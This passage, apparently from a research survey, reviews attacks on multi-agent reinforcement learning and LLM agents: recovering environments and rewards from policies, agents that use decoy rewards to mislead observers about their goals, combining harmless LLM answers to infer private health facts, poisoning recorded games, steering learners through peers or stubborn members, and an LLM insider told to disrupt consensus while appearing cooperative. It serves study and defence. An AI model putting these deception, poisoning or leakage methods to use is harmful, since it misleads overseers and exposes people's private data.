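An attacker with a copy of a trained policy, or unlimited permission to query it, can freely test it in any situation. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, used such access to recover the environment in which an agent had trained. Their motivating example is an agent that learned to cross a grid with obstacles. When they removed the obstacles, the agent still followed its old route around them. It had memorised the map, so its movements revealed where the obstacles had been.

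The attacker in this study knows what the agent can observe and do, and how it is rewarded, but not the floor plan. It can query the policy for an action in any situation but can't inspect the network. Pan and colleagues created 20 random floor plans of 7 by 7 cells. A simulated robot measured its distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions and learned to reach a fixed goal.

Pan and colleagues' attack starts with many random guesses at the floor plan. For each guess, it computes the best policy for that map and counts the situations in which this policy agrees with the robot's. It keeps the best guesses, combines parts of them, changes a few cells at random and repeats. They ran this genetic search from eight starting points for each floor plan and kept the guess whose policy agreed best with the robot's.

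| Search method | Correct cells, robot reveals only its chosen action | Correct cells, robot reveals action probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 61% | 69% |
| Search by reinforcement learning | 82% | 71% |
| Genetic search | 90% | 96% |

On a map of 49 cells, the genetic search got about five cells wrong in the first case and two in the second. Random guessing with the same scoring already got more than 60% right, so the high percentages overstate how much the genetic search added. The two kinds of robot also used different learning algorithms. Pan and colleagues think the second kind was easier to attack because probabilities contain more information than a single choice. Someone watching a real robot would have to estimate those probabilities from many visits to the same spot, and couldn't place the robot wherever they liked.

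Pan and colleagues also considered an attacker that has a short list of possible environments and wants to know which one a policy was trained in. The attacker trains its own "shadow" policies in each candidate environment and records how well each policy performs in every candidate. It then trains a classifier to predict a policy's training environment from its scores, and applies the classifier to the victim's scores.

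| Simulation | Candidates | Accuracy by chance | Attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot | 6 | 17% | 81% |
| Two-legged "half-cheetah" | 6 | 17% | 82% |
| Two-legged walker | 9 | 11% | 89% |
| Racing car | 5 | 20% | 94% |

The surfaces that the racing car might have been trained on differed in how slippery they were. A car trained on normal surfaces drove equally well on normal, rough and very rough ones, so the attacker couldn't identify the training surface by looking for the one on which the car did best. The attacker could still identify it from the pattern of scores across all the surfaces.

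Pan and colleagues suggest training policies to work in many environments, because a robot that plans its route from what it sees doesn't need to memorise any one building. They didn't test this defence or measure its drawbacks. It would probably require more training, and might reduce the agent's reward in the original building if the agent stopped using shortcuts that work only there. It wouldn't hide the agent's goal, since a robot that plans well in every building still travels to its goal.

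### Reconstructing what an agent wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. *Inverse Game Theory* poses the same problem for several players, where the goal is to find the utilities that led to the behaviour observed in a game. Neither problem has a unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy equally good, so it explains any behaviour. An attacker therefore has to add assumptions, such as that the agent's choices are clearly better than the alternatives.

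Designers have tried to block such inferences with differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation so that its result says little about any small part of the data. Applied to rewards, the guarantee is

P(policy | r) ≤ e^ε × P(policy | r′) + δ,

where r and r′ are any two reward functions within a distance of 1 of each other, "policy" can stand for any set of possible results, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely under one reward function as under the other, apart from δ. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000.

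Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested whether this protects rewards in practice. They used 24 versions of a game in which an agent crosses a frozen lake, half on 5-by-5 grids and half on 10-by-10 grids. They trained agents with eight private algorithms at nine privacy budgets, including one with no noise, and repeated each test ten times. The attacker knew the environment and the finished policy, and used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward of every cell.

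Prakash and colleagues used four measures of distance between true and reconstructed rewards, and found no relationship with the budget for any algorithm. If the noise had worked as intended, reconstructions should have become more accurate as the budget increased. The researchers conclude that protecting the privacy of the policy doesn't protect the privacy of the reward.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the attack wasn't very good. At the smallest budget, the neural-network methods added noise with a standard deviation of about 94,000, on a scale where the protected data could change an update by at most 1. A policy trained with that much noise can hardly have learned anything about the rewards. If the attacker's reconstruction from it was no worse than from a policy trained without noise, both reconstructions may have been poor. Some of the published maps show success,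 including one in which the attacker located a bar of obstacles, but others mark dead ends as valuable. The experiment shows that the privacy budget didn't predict the attacker's error, but not that an attacker can reliably infer the rewards.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a gap, because the guarantee covers reward functions within a distance of 1 and an attacker may care about much larger differences. Suppose a prize worth 10 is in one of two corners. The two reward functions are about 14 apart, so getting from one to the other takes 15 steps of at most 1. Leaving δ aside, the guarantee limits the likelihood ratio only to e^(15ε). At ε = 1, the ratio could be as high as 3.3 million, so the guarantee would allow the policy to reveal the right corner almost with certainty.

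Noise also reduces reward, by an amount that depended on the method. Most of the private algorithms earned similar returns at a given budget, but one that adds noise to the agent's estimates of future reward did much worse, and the experiment did not detect any protection from it.

### Why randomising leaves the ranking visible

An agent can randomise its actions instead of adding noise during training. One method makes the agent's behaviour as random as possible while keeping its expected reward above a chosen minimum. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, prove that this method still reveals how the agent ranks every possible policy. The result holds for any minimum above what completely random behaviour would earn. It assumes that the observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each situation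 and uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning designed for partly random agents.

Suppose rangers visit one of three sites each day, and a visit is worth 3 at the first site, 2 at the second and 1 at the third. They don't want poachers to learn these values. Under the most random policy that earns a given average, they visit each site with a probability proportional to e^(λ × value), where a smaller λ means more randomness. If λ is 0.2, the rangers visit the three sites 40%, 33% and 27% of the time and earn 2.13 on average. Completely random visits would earn 2, and always visiting the first site would earn 3.

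The rangers have given up most of the benefit of knowing the values, yet the frequencies still rank the sites correctly. The observer can also tell that the values are evenly spaced, because the ratios 40/33 and 33/27 are nearly equal. More randomness only increases the number of patrols the observer has to watch. At λ = 0.2, it takes several hundred patrols to clearly distinguish the difference between 40% and 33% from chance.

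Chirra and colleagues also tested observers that had only ten recorded runs, in simulations of network security and a frozen lake, and in randomly generated environments. The observers used the randomised agent's behaviour to reconstruct rewards that led to almost optimal policies, even when the agent's minimum reward was set low.

### Misleading the observer

Chirra and colleagues propose that the agent should mislead the observer instead. They give it a second, false reward, r⁻, which is high for behaviour unlike its best policy. The agent then chooses its policy to

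maximise expected r⁻, provided that expected r ≥ E_min,

where r is its true reward and E_min is the lowest average it will accept. The cost is therefore a choice. An agent that could earn E\* gives up at most E\* − E_min.

In the patrol example, suppose the false reward is 1 for visiting the second site and 0 for the others, and the rangers again require an average of at least 2.13. They now visit the second site 87% of the time, the first 13%, and the third never. Their average is still 0.87 × 2 + 0.13 × 3 = 2.13, but an observer who believes that rangers go where the value is highest will wrongly pick the second site.

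The decoy works here because the second site is good enough for the rangers to visit often. If the false reward favoured the third site instead, the rangers could visit that site at most 43.5% of the time without falling below 2.13. They would have to visit the first site the other 56.5% of the time, so the best site would still look best.

Chirra and colleagues compared their method with one that adds noise during training. They used two measures of how closely an observer's reconstructed reward matched the true one. The first is correlation, and the second is a distance that ignores differences that never affect which policy is better. A lower correlation or a greater distance means the reward was better hidden.

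| Environment | Measure | Noise | False reward based on whole paths | False reward based on visit frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | Correlation | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Random environments | Distance | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Four rooms | Correlation | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Four rooms | Distance | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Frozen lake | Correlation | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Frozen lake | Distance | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

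The better version of the deceptive method hid the reward slightly better than noise in two of the environments and about equally well in the third. The other version did worse than noise in all three. The stronger argument for deception is that it lets the designer set a minimum reward. With noise, the reward in the four-rooms environment varied so much between training runs that a designer could hardly predict how much reward would be lost.

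Deception works only while the observer doesn't understand the agent's method. A poacher who knows that the rangers use their second-best site as a decoy can work out the ranking from the patrols, because the most visited site is the second best and the next most visited is the best. More generally, an observer who knows the agent's algorithm can compute what the agent would do under each possible reward and apply Bayes' rule, as in the two-type game. If different rewards lead to different behaviour, enough observation will tell them apart.

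Chirra and colleagues tested observers who knew they were being deceived. These observers divided the agent's most visited situations into clusters and reconstructed the reward from only one cluster, chosen either at random or because the agent visited it most. They did worse than observers who ignored the deception. But neither strategy used knowledge of how the agent produces its deceptive behaviour, so the results don't show how well the method would withstand an observer who had that knowledge. A designer could make such an observer's task harder by choosing the decoy at random and keeping the choice secret.

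### Harmless answers that add up

Agents built on language models usually reveal information by answering questions. An attacker can combine answers from several agents just as an observer combines several moves. If three independent answers each rule out nine people in ten, together they narrow a list of 1,000 employees to one, although each alone would leave 100.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios to measure this risk. Each agent holds one table that seems harmless by itself. In their leading example, one agent knows customers' names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third holds insurance claims. Together the tables reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and is probably worried about his heart. The scenarios also include harmless questions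 that require information from several agents, so that a defence can't score well by refusing everything.

The attacker was a language model, Qwen3-32B. Patil and colleagues gave it a correct plan for combining the answers so that poor planning wouldn't make the defending agents look safer than they were. The defending agents used Qwen3-32B, Gemini-2.5-pro or GPT-5.

Patil and colleagues propose two main defences. In the "theory of mind" defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and might do with another answer, and refuses if the answer looks dangerous. In the "consensus" defence, the agents share their records of past questions and answers and vote on each new request, and a single vote against blocks it. They also tested a simpler arrangement in which one agent casts several votes. The next table gives the percentage of sensitive cases in which the attacker failed,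 followed by the percentage of harmless cases in which the questioner succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| List of sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent, several votes | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
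| Consensus | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With step-by-step reasoning only, the two figures add up to exactly 100% for Qwen and Gemini. The questioner therefore failed equally often on sensitive and harmless tasks, which suggests that these agents weren't distinguishing between them. Many of the "blocked" attacks may have failed because the attacker made mistakes in collecting or combining the answers, so a more capable attacker would probably extract more.

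The theory-of-mind defence stops most attacks but lowers harmless success by 12 to 13 percentage points with Qwen and Gemini, and by 2 points with GPT-5. The consensus defence slightly raises harmless success compared with reasoning alone for all three models. Patil and colleagues call it the best balance between privacy and usefulness, which is clearest for Gemini. With Qwen, one agent casting several votes achieved almost the same average of the two percentages, and GPT-5 did as well with only the list and past questions.

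A stricter measure pairs an attack with a matching harmless task, and counts the pair as a success only if the agents stop the attack and allow the task. The consensus defence succeeded on 53% of pairs with Qwen, 62% with Gemini and 58% with GPT-5.

Both defences also rely on a list of combinations the designers consider sensitive. The link between John and a heart problem is on the list, so the agents only have to recognise questions that lead to it. An attacker with a separate goal may want a combination that nobody thought to list, such as which employees are likely to leave or which supplier a company depends on. Patil and colleagues' results don't show how often the agents would block questions about unlisted combinations.

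Refusal can also reveal information. Suppose someone asks an agent whether a customer has a heart condition, and the agent answers "no" if the customer is healthy but refuses if the customer is ill. The questioner then learns as much from the refusal as from a "yes". To avoid this, the agent has to base its decision to refuse on the question and what the questioner already knows, not on the true answer. It must then refuse the question about healthy customers too, even when the questioner has a harmless reason to know.

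## How can an attacker steer what other agents learn?

An attacker may want other agents to behave in a particular way, regardless of who wins. Agents that are still learning are good targets because they may keep what they learn after the attacker has gone. An attacker can also redirect an agent that has finished training. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) describes an attack that altered the images a Pong-playing agent saw until it aimed for the centre of its opponent's line.

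Researchers usually write the problem of enforcing this behaviour, the attacker's target policy, in this form:

minimise the cost of interference, provided that the target policy is better for the victim than any other policy by at least ε.

The size of the attack might be measured as the total change the attacker makes to recorded rewards. The margin ε allows for learners that settle for a policy slightly below the best. With several learners, the target must be the only equilibrium, because otherwise they may settle on another. The victims' payoffs matter to the attacker only because they determine what the victims choose.

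### Matching pennies with one false payoff

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The row player receives 1 from the column player if the coins match and pays 1 if they differ.

| Row player's payoff | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 1 | −1 |
| Row shows tails | −1 | 1 |

In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability, and the value of the game is 0. An attacker wants both players to show heads every time. The row player would have no reason to change, but the column player could win by switching to tails.

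Suppose the players learn the payoffs from a table that the attacker can edit. If the attacker raises the entry for (heads, tails) from −1 to just above 1, the column player believes it would lose slightly more by switching to tails than by staying with heads. Neither player now wants to switch, so (heads, heads) is an equilibrium. It is the only one, because if a two-player zero-sum game had a second equilibrium, a player could switch to its policy from that equilibrium without doing worse, and here either player would do worse by switching.

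The attacker changes the entries by just over 2 in total, which raises the value of the game from 0 to 1. The attacker doesn't care about the value, and could have produced a different one with the same total change by also lowering the (heads, heads) entry. The next table uses a margin of 0.01.

| False payoff for (heads, heads) | False payoff for (heads, tails) | Total change | Value of the false game |
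|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 0 |
| −0.99 | −0.98 | 2.01 | −0.99 |

Only the first version contains a payoff outside the normal range of −1 to 1. The third leaves the game's value at 0, so a defender who checked only whether the game was still fair would miss it. In all four cases, the row player wins 1 in every real round as long as both players follow what they learned.

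### Poisoning recorded games

*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for any two-player zero-sum game, including games with many steps. Two learners compute an equilibrium from a set of recorded games, but the attacker changes the recorded rewards before the learners see them. In games with several steps, the changed rewards must make the attacker's target a strict equilibrium in every situation at every step, counting future rewards. These conditions are all linear, so a standard optimisation method quickly finds an attack that keeps these changes small.

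The attacker only needs to know a range of payoffs that the victims might infer from the data, not exactly how they learn. It succeeds if the target is the only equilibrium of every game in that range. Cautious learners are therefore harder to fool. In matching pennies, if the learners allow for an error of up to 0.2 in each payoff, the attack cost rises from just over 2 to just over 2.4. If they allow for an error of 0.5, no false payoffs between −1 and 1 will work.

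Wu and colleagues prove a more general condition for games with H steps and payoffs between −b and b. An attack exists whenever the learners' allowance for error in each reward is at most (b − ε)/4H and the records include every move by one player against the other's target move. Attacks may also exist when the allowance is larger.

In one test, the records covered only five of the nine possible pairs of moves in rock-paper-scissors, and the attacker wanted both players to choose rock. Rock against rock is a tie, so the attack favoured neither player. It changed two records so that paper lost narrowly to rock, which altered the payoffs by a total of 2.02. A simpler attack that pushed the payoffs to their limits altered them by a total of 4.

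Another experiment used matching pennies with random rewards, between 0 and 1 for a match and between −1 and 0 otherwise. To make (heads, heads) the only equilibrium, the attack changed the recorded rewards by a total of 1.06 on average with one record of each pair of moves, 9.09 with ten and 99.47 with a hundred. The average change per record stayed about the same as the database grew. The two simpler attacks tested required roughly twice as much total change or more.

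Matching pennies also models a penalty kick, in which the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to raise or lower the number of goals. Someone who had bet on the total would want this, and wouldn't care which team scored.

This method can't generally make learners adopt a policy that randomises, because the probabilities in such an equilibrium depend on the exact payoffs. For example, if the learners think a match on heads is worth 1.1 instead of 1, the column player's probability of showing heads falls from 50% to 48.8%. An attacker who is at all unsure what payoffs the learners will infer can't be certain which probabilities they will adopt.

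### Steering a learner through its peer

An attacker that can't alter a victim's data may still be able to control another agent in the victim's environment. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that changes how a victim's peer behaves while the victim is learning. The victim receives genuine rewards and learns the best response to the peer's altered behaviour. The attacker tries to change that behaviour as little as possible, since a large change would be easier to notice.

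One of their examples could describe two robots that have to lift a load together. The victim receives a reward of 1 if it goes to the same loading dock as its peer, 0 if it goes to the other dock, and, say, 0.7 if it stays at its charging station. The peer normally goes to dock A, so the victim learns to go there too. The attacker wants the victim to stay at the station.

Let x be the probability that the peer goes to dock A. The victim expects a reward of x at dock A, 1 − x at dock B and 0.7 at the station. For the station to be better by at least 0.1, neither dock can be worth more than 0.6, so x must be between 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker changes the peer's behavior least by choosing x = 0.6, which moves 40% of the peer's visits from dock A to dock B.

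If the station were worth less than 0.5, the peer could not make the victim stay there whatever it did, because one of the docks is always worth at least 0.5. An attacker who could edit the victim's rewards would raise the reward for staying to 1.1. An attacker who can change rewards without limit can always enforce a target policy, but one who only controls a peer may not be able to.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack through a peer exists is NP-hard, so the computation may take too long in large environments. The peer's behaviour affects both the victim's rewards and the situations the victim encounters, and these effects interact. The problem becomes easy when the peer influences only the rewards and the victim keeps encountering every situation.

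They tested search methods in a small navigation task and in a simulated warehouse where the victim decides how much stock to buy and the attacker controls demand. The attacker wanted the victim to restock only up to seven items. The search worked best when it changed the peer's policy in small steps and took the cost into account.

Imprecise learners were harder to steer. In the robot example, the station can be better than both docks by at most 0.2, so a learner that accepts any policy within 0.3 of the best might still go to a dock. Attacks were also harder when the attacker had only partial control of the peer. With a margin of 0.1, the attacker would have to control the robot's peer at least 40% of the time and send it to dock B whenever it did.

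In further experiments, the victim learned to move towards a goal, and the attacker wanted it to stop some distance away. Attackers trained against a learning victim generally did better than random or hand-written ones, at least when the training put enough weight on the target. In the two-dimensional version, however, an attacker trained against a victim that acted randomly came about as close to the target, so attackers may not always need a good model of the victim.

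### Changing rewards and actions during training

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) considers an attacker that sits between the agents and their environment throughout training. The attacker can replace an agent's action before the environment receives it, and change a reward before the agent receives it. The agents don't know that the attacker exists.

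Liu and Lai call an attack efficient and successful if the steps on which the agents depart from the target policy and the steps on which the attacker intervenes both become rare as a share of all steps. They prove that in some games no attack on actions alone can meet this standard, and neither can an attack on rewards alone if the false rewards must stay within the normal range. They assume that the attacker's rule depends only on the current step and situation.

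An example with one learner shows the problem. Suppose a courier chooses a slow or a quick route each morning and earns 0.1 either way. In the afternoon, it earns 1 in a busy district or 0.1 in a quiet one. The quick route always leads to the busy district, and the slow route leads there half the time. The attacker wants the courier to take the slow route, perhaps because it passes the attacker's shop.

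| Attack on mornings when the courier chooses the quick route | Expected daily reward, slow route | Expected daily reward, quick route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| Set the morning reward to 0 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Send the courier along the slow route | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Do both | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Lowering the morning reward alone isn't enough, because the courier still reaches the busy district. The attacker could also cut the reward for busy afternoons, but it would then have to interfere on about half of the days when the courier chose the slow route, as the attacker wanted. Replacing the courier's action alone makes the two routes equivalent, so the courier has no reason to prefer the slow one. Replacing the action and lowering the morning reward together make the quick route worse, and the attacker does nothing on days when the courier chooses the slow route.

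The attacker could succeed through rewards alone if it could give the courier a reward below −0.35 for a quick morning. Liu and Lai exclude such rewards because they fall outside the usual range and are easy to detect.

Their combined attack works in the same way on any number of agents, and the attacker needs to know only the target policy. For m agents, the expected number of departures from the target is at most

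m × R(T) / R_min,

where R_min is the lowest average reward that the target policy earns any agent in a single step. R(T) is a limit on each agent's regret after T steps, which is the amount it lost by not using the best fixed policy from the start. The attack needs R_min to be above zero.

If a single learner's regret over T steps is at most √T and R_min is 0.1, the learner departs from the target in at most 10% of the first 10,000 steps and at most 1% of the first million. A better learner has lower regret, so it settles on the attacker's target sooner. This agrees with Mohammadi and colleagues' finding that imprecise learners are harder to steer.

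An attacker may also not know which policy maximises its own reward. Liu and Lai's attacker first experiments by overriding every action, then enforces the best policy it has found. For one learning algorithm, they show that using about 10,000 of a million rounds for experiments keeps the attacker's losses and interventions low in proportion to the total. They leave defences to future work.

### Who could get this access?

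The attacker in Liu and Lai's model needs the most access. If it can replace every action, it already controls what happens in the environment. Teaching the agents the target policy still helps because the attacker can intervene less over time, and the agents may continue to follow the policy after the attacker loses access.

An attacker who edits recorded rewards needs access only before training. An employee or an intruder could do it, and so could an outsider if the victims learn from data that other people supply. But the attack works only if the false records go unchecked. If the players in matching pennies kept learning from real rounds, the column player would soon discover that tails wins.

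An attacker may be able to control a peer without breaking into it. In the warehouse example, a large customer could change its own orders. But the attacker still has to predict how the victim will respond. Mohammadi and colleagues' search method for the small environments assumes the attacker knows the environment's rules and the victim's rewards, which a customer would have to estimate.

In the advertising example from the first section, bidder B's owner also runs a website and wants A's software to favour the slots there. The owner probably can't edit A's database or change A's bids, but it could generate false clicks on A's advertisements on its site, which A's software would record as genuine rewards. B could also bid up the price of slots elsewhere to make its owner's site look better value. That would be an attack through a peer, and B would risk winning slots it didn't want.

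### One agent that ignores the others

In some networks, an attacker can steer what other agents learn just by being a member. A team of agents that wants to maximise its average reward while keeping individual rewards private can use consensus learning. Each agent estimates the team's average reward and the long-term value of each situation, corrects these estimates using its own rewards, and then averages them with its neighbours' estimates. It also uses the estimates to adjust its policy.

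*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) proves that a single agent can take over a network in which agents average their estimates with one another. The attacker sends its estimates to the others but ignores theirs.

Suppose five agents estimate a single number. The stubborn agent's estimate is 10, the other four start at 0, and everyone can communicate with everyone else. If all five averaged, they would agree on 2 after one round. If one agent stays at 10, each honest agent's estimate x becomes

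(10 + 4x)/5

in every round. The honest estimates go from 0 to 2, 3.6 and 4.9, reach 8.9 after ten rounds, and keep approaching 10.

The honest agents also keep learning from their own rewards, but the algorithm shrinks these corrections as training goes on, while averaging continues at full strength. So the honest agents end up with the stubborn agent's estimates, and improve their policies for its objective instead of the team's. The proof covers the case of one adversary that sends the same estimates to all its neighbours, where all estimates are linear in a fixed set of features.

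Figura and colleagues also simulated five agents on a 6-by-6 grid, using neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. Each agent had its own destination and lost reward for distance from it and for collisions. After 200 training episodes without an adversary, all five reached their destinations in the example shown. With an adversary, only the adversary reached its destination. The adversary's reward depended on the other agents only through collisions, so agents that had learned to maximise that reward had no reason to go to their own destinations.

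An agent that wants only to reach its own destination is a competitor by the test in the first section, because an ordinary participant could have the same reward. But the adversary can also learn from rewards it makes up, so the same method would work for an attacker whose goal no participant shares.

### Defences for agents that share estimates

In a common defence, each agent discards the highest and lowest values it receives before averaging. Suppose four honest estimates are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attacker sends 10. Discarding one value from each end leaves 2, 3 and 4, with an average of 3. The honest average is 2.5, so the attacker still has some influence, but sending a larger number wouldn't move the result above 3.

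Agents normally exchange long lists of numbers. An attacker can push each number as far as the trimming allows, and these small errors can add up to a large one. To limit this, *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) has each agent convert a neighbour's list into a single number, an estimate of how far that neighbour's latest reward differed from what the neighbour expected. The agent then trims and averages these single numbers, so an attacker has only one quantity to manipulate.

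Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' policies end up near one that is locally best for the honest team. The proof requires that no honest agent has more than H attackers among its neighbours, that the attackers' own policies eventually settle, and that the network is "(2H + 1)-robust". A network is (2H + 1)-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. A fully connected network of five agents just meets this robustness condition for one attacker.

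The guarantee covers what the honest agents learn while attackers act in the same environment. It doesn't stop an attacker from, for example, blocking another agent's path. A policy "near" the best one may also not be very close to it. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) reports that earlier defences of this kind all get agents only to within a neighbourhood of the best policy, and that the size of this neighbourhood is generally hard to determine. Checking the robustness condition is also impractical for large networks.

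Lee and Panagou propose a method that recovers exactly the result the agents would have reached without an attack. Agents pass on their neighbours' messages as well as their own, and each agent compares the copies it receives. For instance, if an attacker can alter only one message at a time, an agent that receives three copies by separate routes can trust the version that appears at least twice. The proof requires the network to have enough separate routes, which is quick to check.

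The method assumes that every agent is honest and that attackers can tamper only with the links between them, so it wouldn't stop the stubborn agent, whose messages are genuine. Its neighbours would receive several matching copies of an estimate that serves only the stubborn agent.

### An insider that wants no agreement

Agents built on language models may also need to reach a joint decision, but they do so by exchanging written messages. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an insider that wants to prevent or delay the others' agreement and has no preference about which decision they reach. The other agents don't retrain during the conversation, so the insider affects only what they decide.

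Three honest agents and one insider each had a position on a line from 0 to 20. In each round, they sent short messages and chose new positions, and the honest agents had ten rounds to reach the same position. All the honest agents used the language model GPT-4o. Their instructions made them stubborn, suggestible or neutral, which affected how they reacted to the insider.

One insider was a language model instructed to disrupt the group while appearing cooperative. Another learned by trial and error in a simulation that predicted how each type of agent would move. This second insider chose positions and sent them in messages with fixed wording. A third used the same learned policy but had to infer the other agents' types from their moves and messages in an initial episode.

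| Honest agents | No insider | Insider with instructions only | Trained insider, types known | Trained insider, types inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten combinations | 95% | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| Two stubborn, one suggestible | 96% | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| Three suggestible | 96% | 72% | 82% | 82% |
| Two stubborn, one neutral | 82% | 92% | 96% | 96% |

The percentages show how often the honest agents agreed in time. All three insiders reduced agreement on average, but the honest agents still agreed in more than four out of five episodes. They also took slightly longer, averaging 4.9 rounds with the trained insider compared with 4.3 without one.

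Sun and colleagues conclude that the trained insider is more effective than the one with instructions only, but the evidence is weak. Each combination had 50 runs per setting, so chance could easily produce the difference between 86% and 83%. In the group of two stubborn agents and one neutral agent, agreement was more frequent with any of the insiders than without one. Chance may explain part of this. The comparison runs also replaced the insider with an extra neutral agent, so four honest agents may have had to agree instead of three.

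The insider wanted to know the other agents' types to predict their reactions, whereas a spy would want that information for its own sake. The insider identified every type correctly after one episode, which explains why the last two columns are so similar. But the honest agents were instructed to sound stubborn, willing to follow others or cooperative, so their types were easy to recognise from their messages. The experiment also had no trained insider that ignored the types, so it doesn't show how much inferring them helped.

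Sun and colleagues didn't test any defences. A group could discard extreme positions, as in consensus learning, but an insider could still influence the others through what it wrote.

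## Does preparing for the worst opponent protect against other goals?

A team that doesn't know what an attacker wants can prepare for the attacker that would reduce its reward the most. In worst-case training, the agents learn while an adversary controls one of them and tries to minimize the team's reward. The designers look for the team policy that guarantees the most reward under these attacks. No attacker with the same powers can push the reward below that guaranteed level, whatever its goal, as in McMahan and colleagues' model of a single victim. However, the guarantee doesn't cover harms that the reward doesn't measure.

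### What caution costs

Suppose a robot can either carry crates with a partner or move small boxes alone. Carrying crates is worth 100 if the partner always does its part and 0 if it never does. Moving boxes is worth 40 whatever the partner does. A robot trained for the worst case moves boxes, because that guarantees 40.

Now suppose an attacker controls the partner and makes it skip one job in ten to run errands elsewhere. Carrying crates would still earn 90, so the team would lose 10 to the attack, whereas it gives up 60 by defending. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) object to worst-case training because an attacker with its own objective may behave quite unlike the worst case, and the policy with the best guarantee may then be far from the best reply.

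In one example of overcaution from their experiments, a team trained with RAP, an existing method that uses a population of worst-case adversaries, scored 0.57 on a navigation task with no attacker present. A team with ordinary training scored 0.99. Scores are scaled so that 0 is about the lowest reward in the comparison and 1 is about the highest.

The guarantee may also be weaker in practice than in theory. Training improves the team and the adversary in small steps, and it can stop when no small step helps either side, even if a much more harmful adversary exists. The team may learn to resist only the adversary it trained against. In one StarCraft scenario, the RAP team won 58% of games against the adversary from its own training, but 8% against one that Kazari and Dán had trained for a different method. If the first adversary had been the worst possible, no other with the same powers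 could have done more damage.

Researchers often train a defence against one kind of attack. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several robust teams, each trained by default under a single named attack, such as noise in the observations or a coordinated change to several agents' actions.

### Working out which teammate to trust

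A team can be less cautious if it can tell which agents are compromised. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives every agent one of two types, cooperative or adversarial, which stays fixed for an episode. The agents don't see each other's types, so each keeps a belief about them, updates it from what it observes, and uses it to choose actions.

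In the crate example, let p be the probability that the partner is a saboteur who never helps. Carrying crates is worth 100(1 − p) on average, which is more than the 40 from boxes when p is below 0.6. A robot that starts at p = 0.1 should therefore carry crates. If honest partners never fail, a single failure raises p to 1, and the robot should switch to boxes.

Li and colleagues prove that, against a worst-case adversary, such a policy eventually does at least as well as one that uses only the starting probabilities. The proof assumes that agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which would require them to know their teammates' policies. In the experiments, a neural network estimates the beliefs instead.

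Averaged over several kinds of attack, the method earned about 6% more than the comparison methods in both a simple matrix game and a food-gathering task, and 25% more in a StarCraft battle. In StarCraft, two agents on a comparison team that kept no beliefs about its members mistook an advancing adversary for a teammate coming to help. They stepped back, which left an injured teammate exposed to enemy fire.

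The experiments also show that protection against one method of attack can work against another. Li and colleagues' team of agents withstood false observations although it had trained only against altered actions. They explain that a false observation harms the team only by changing what the deceived agent does. However, a defence designed for false observations failed against altered actions.

This is evidence about an attacker's methods, not its goals. Li and colleagues allow only two types of agent, so the team in their model has to treat every compromised agent as trying to minimise the team's reward.

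### Grading attackers by the damage they do

Kazari and Dán allow a continuum of attacker types from 0 to 1. Type 0 is cooperative, type 1 minimises the team's reward, and the types in between have other reward functions. The team's regret against an attacker is the reward it could have earned by preparing for that attacker, minus the reward it earned. They aim to keep average regret low.

No team can train against infinitely many attackers, and honest agents never see an attacker's reward function. They can only see how much reward they lose. Kazari and Dán therefore group attackers by the damage they do, using a team with ordinary training as the yardstick. Vmax is what this reference team earns when nobody attacks, and Vmin is the least it can earn when an attacker controls a particular member. If the team earns V under some attack, then

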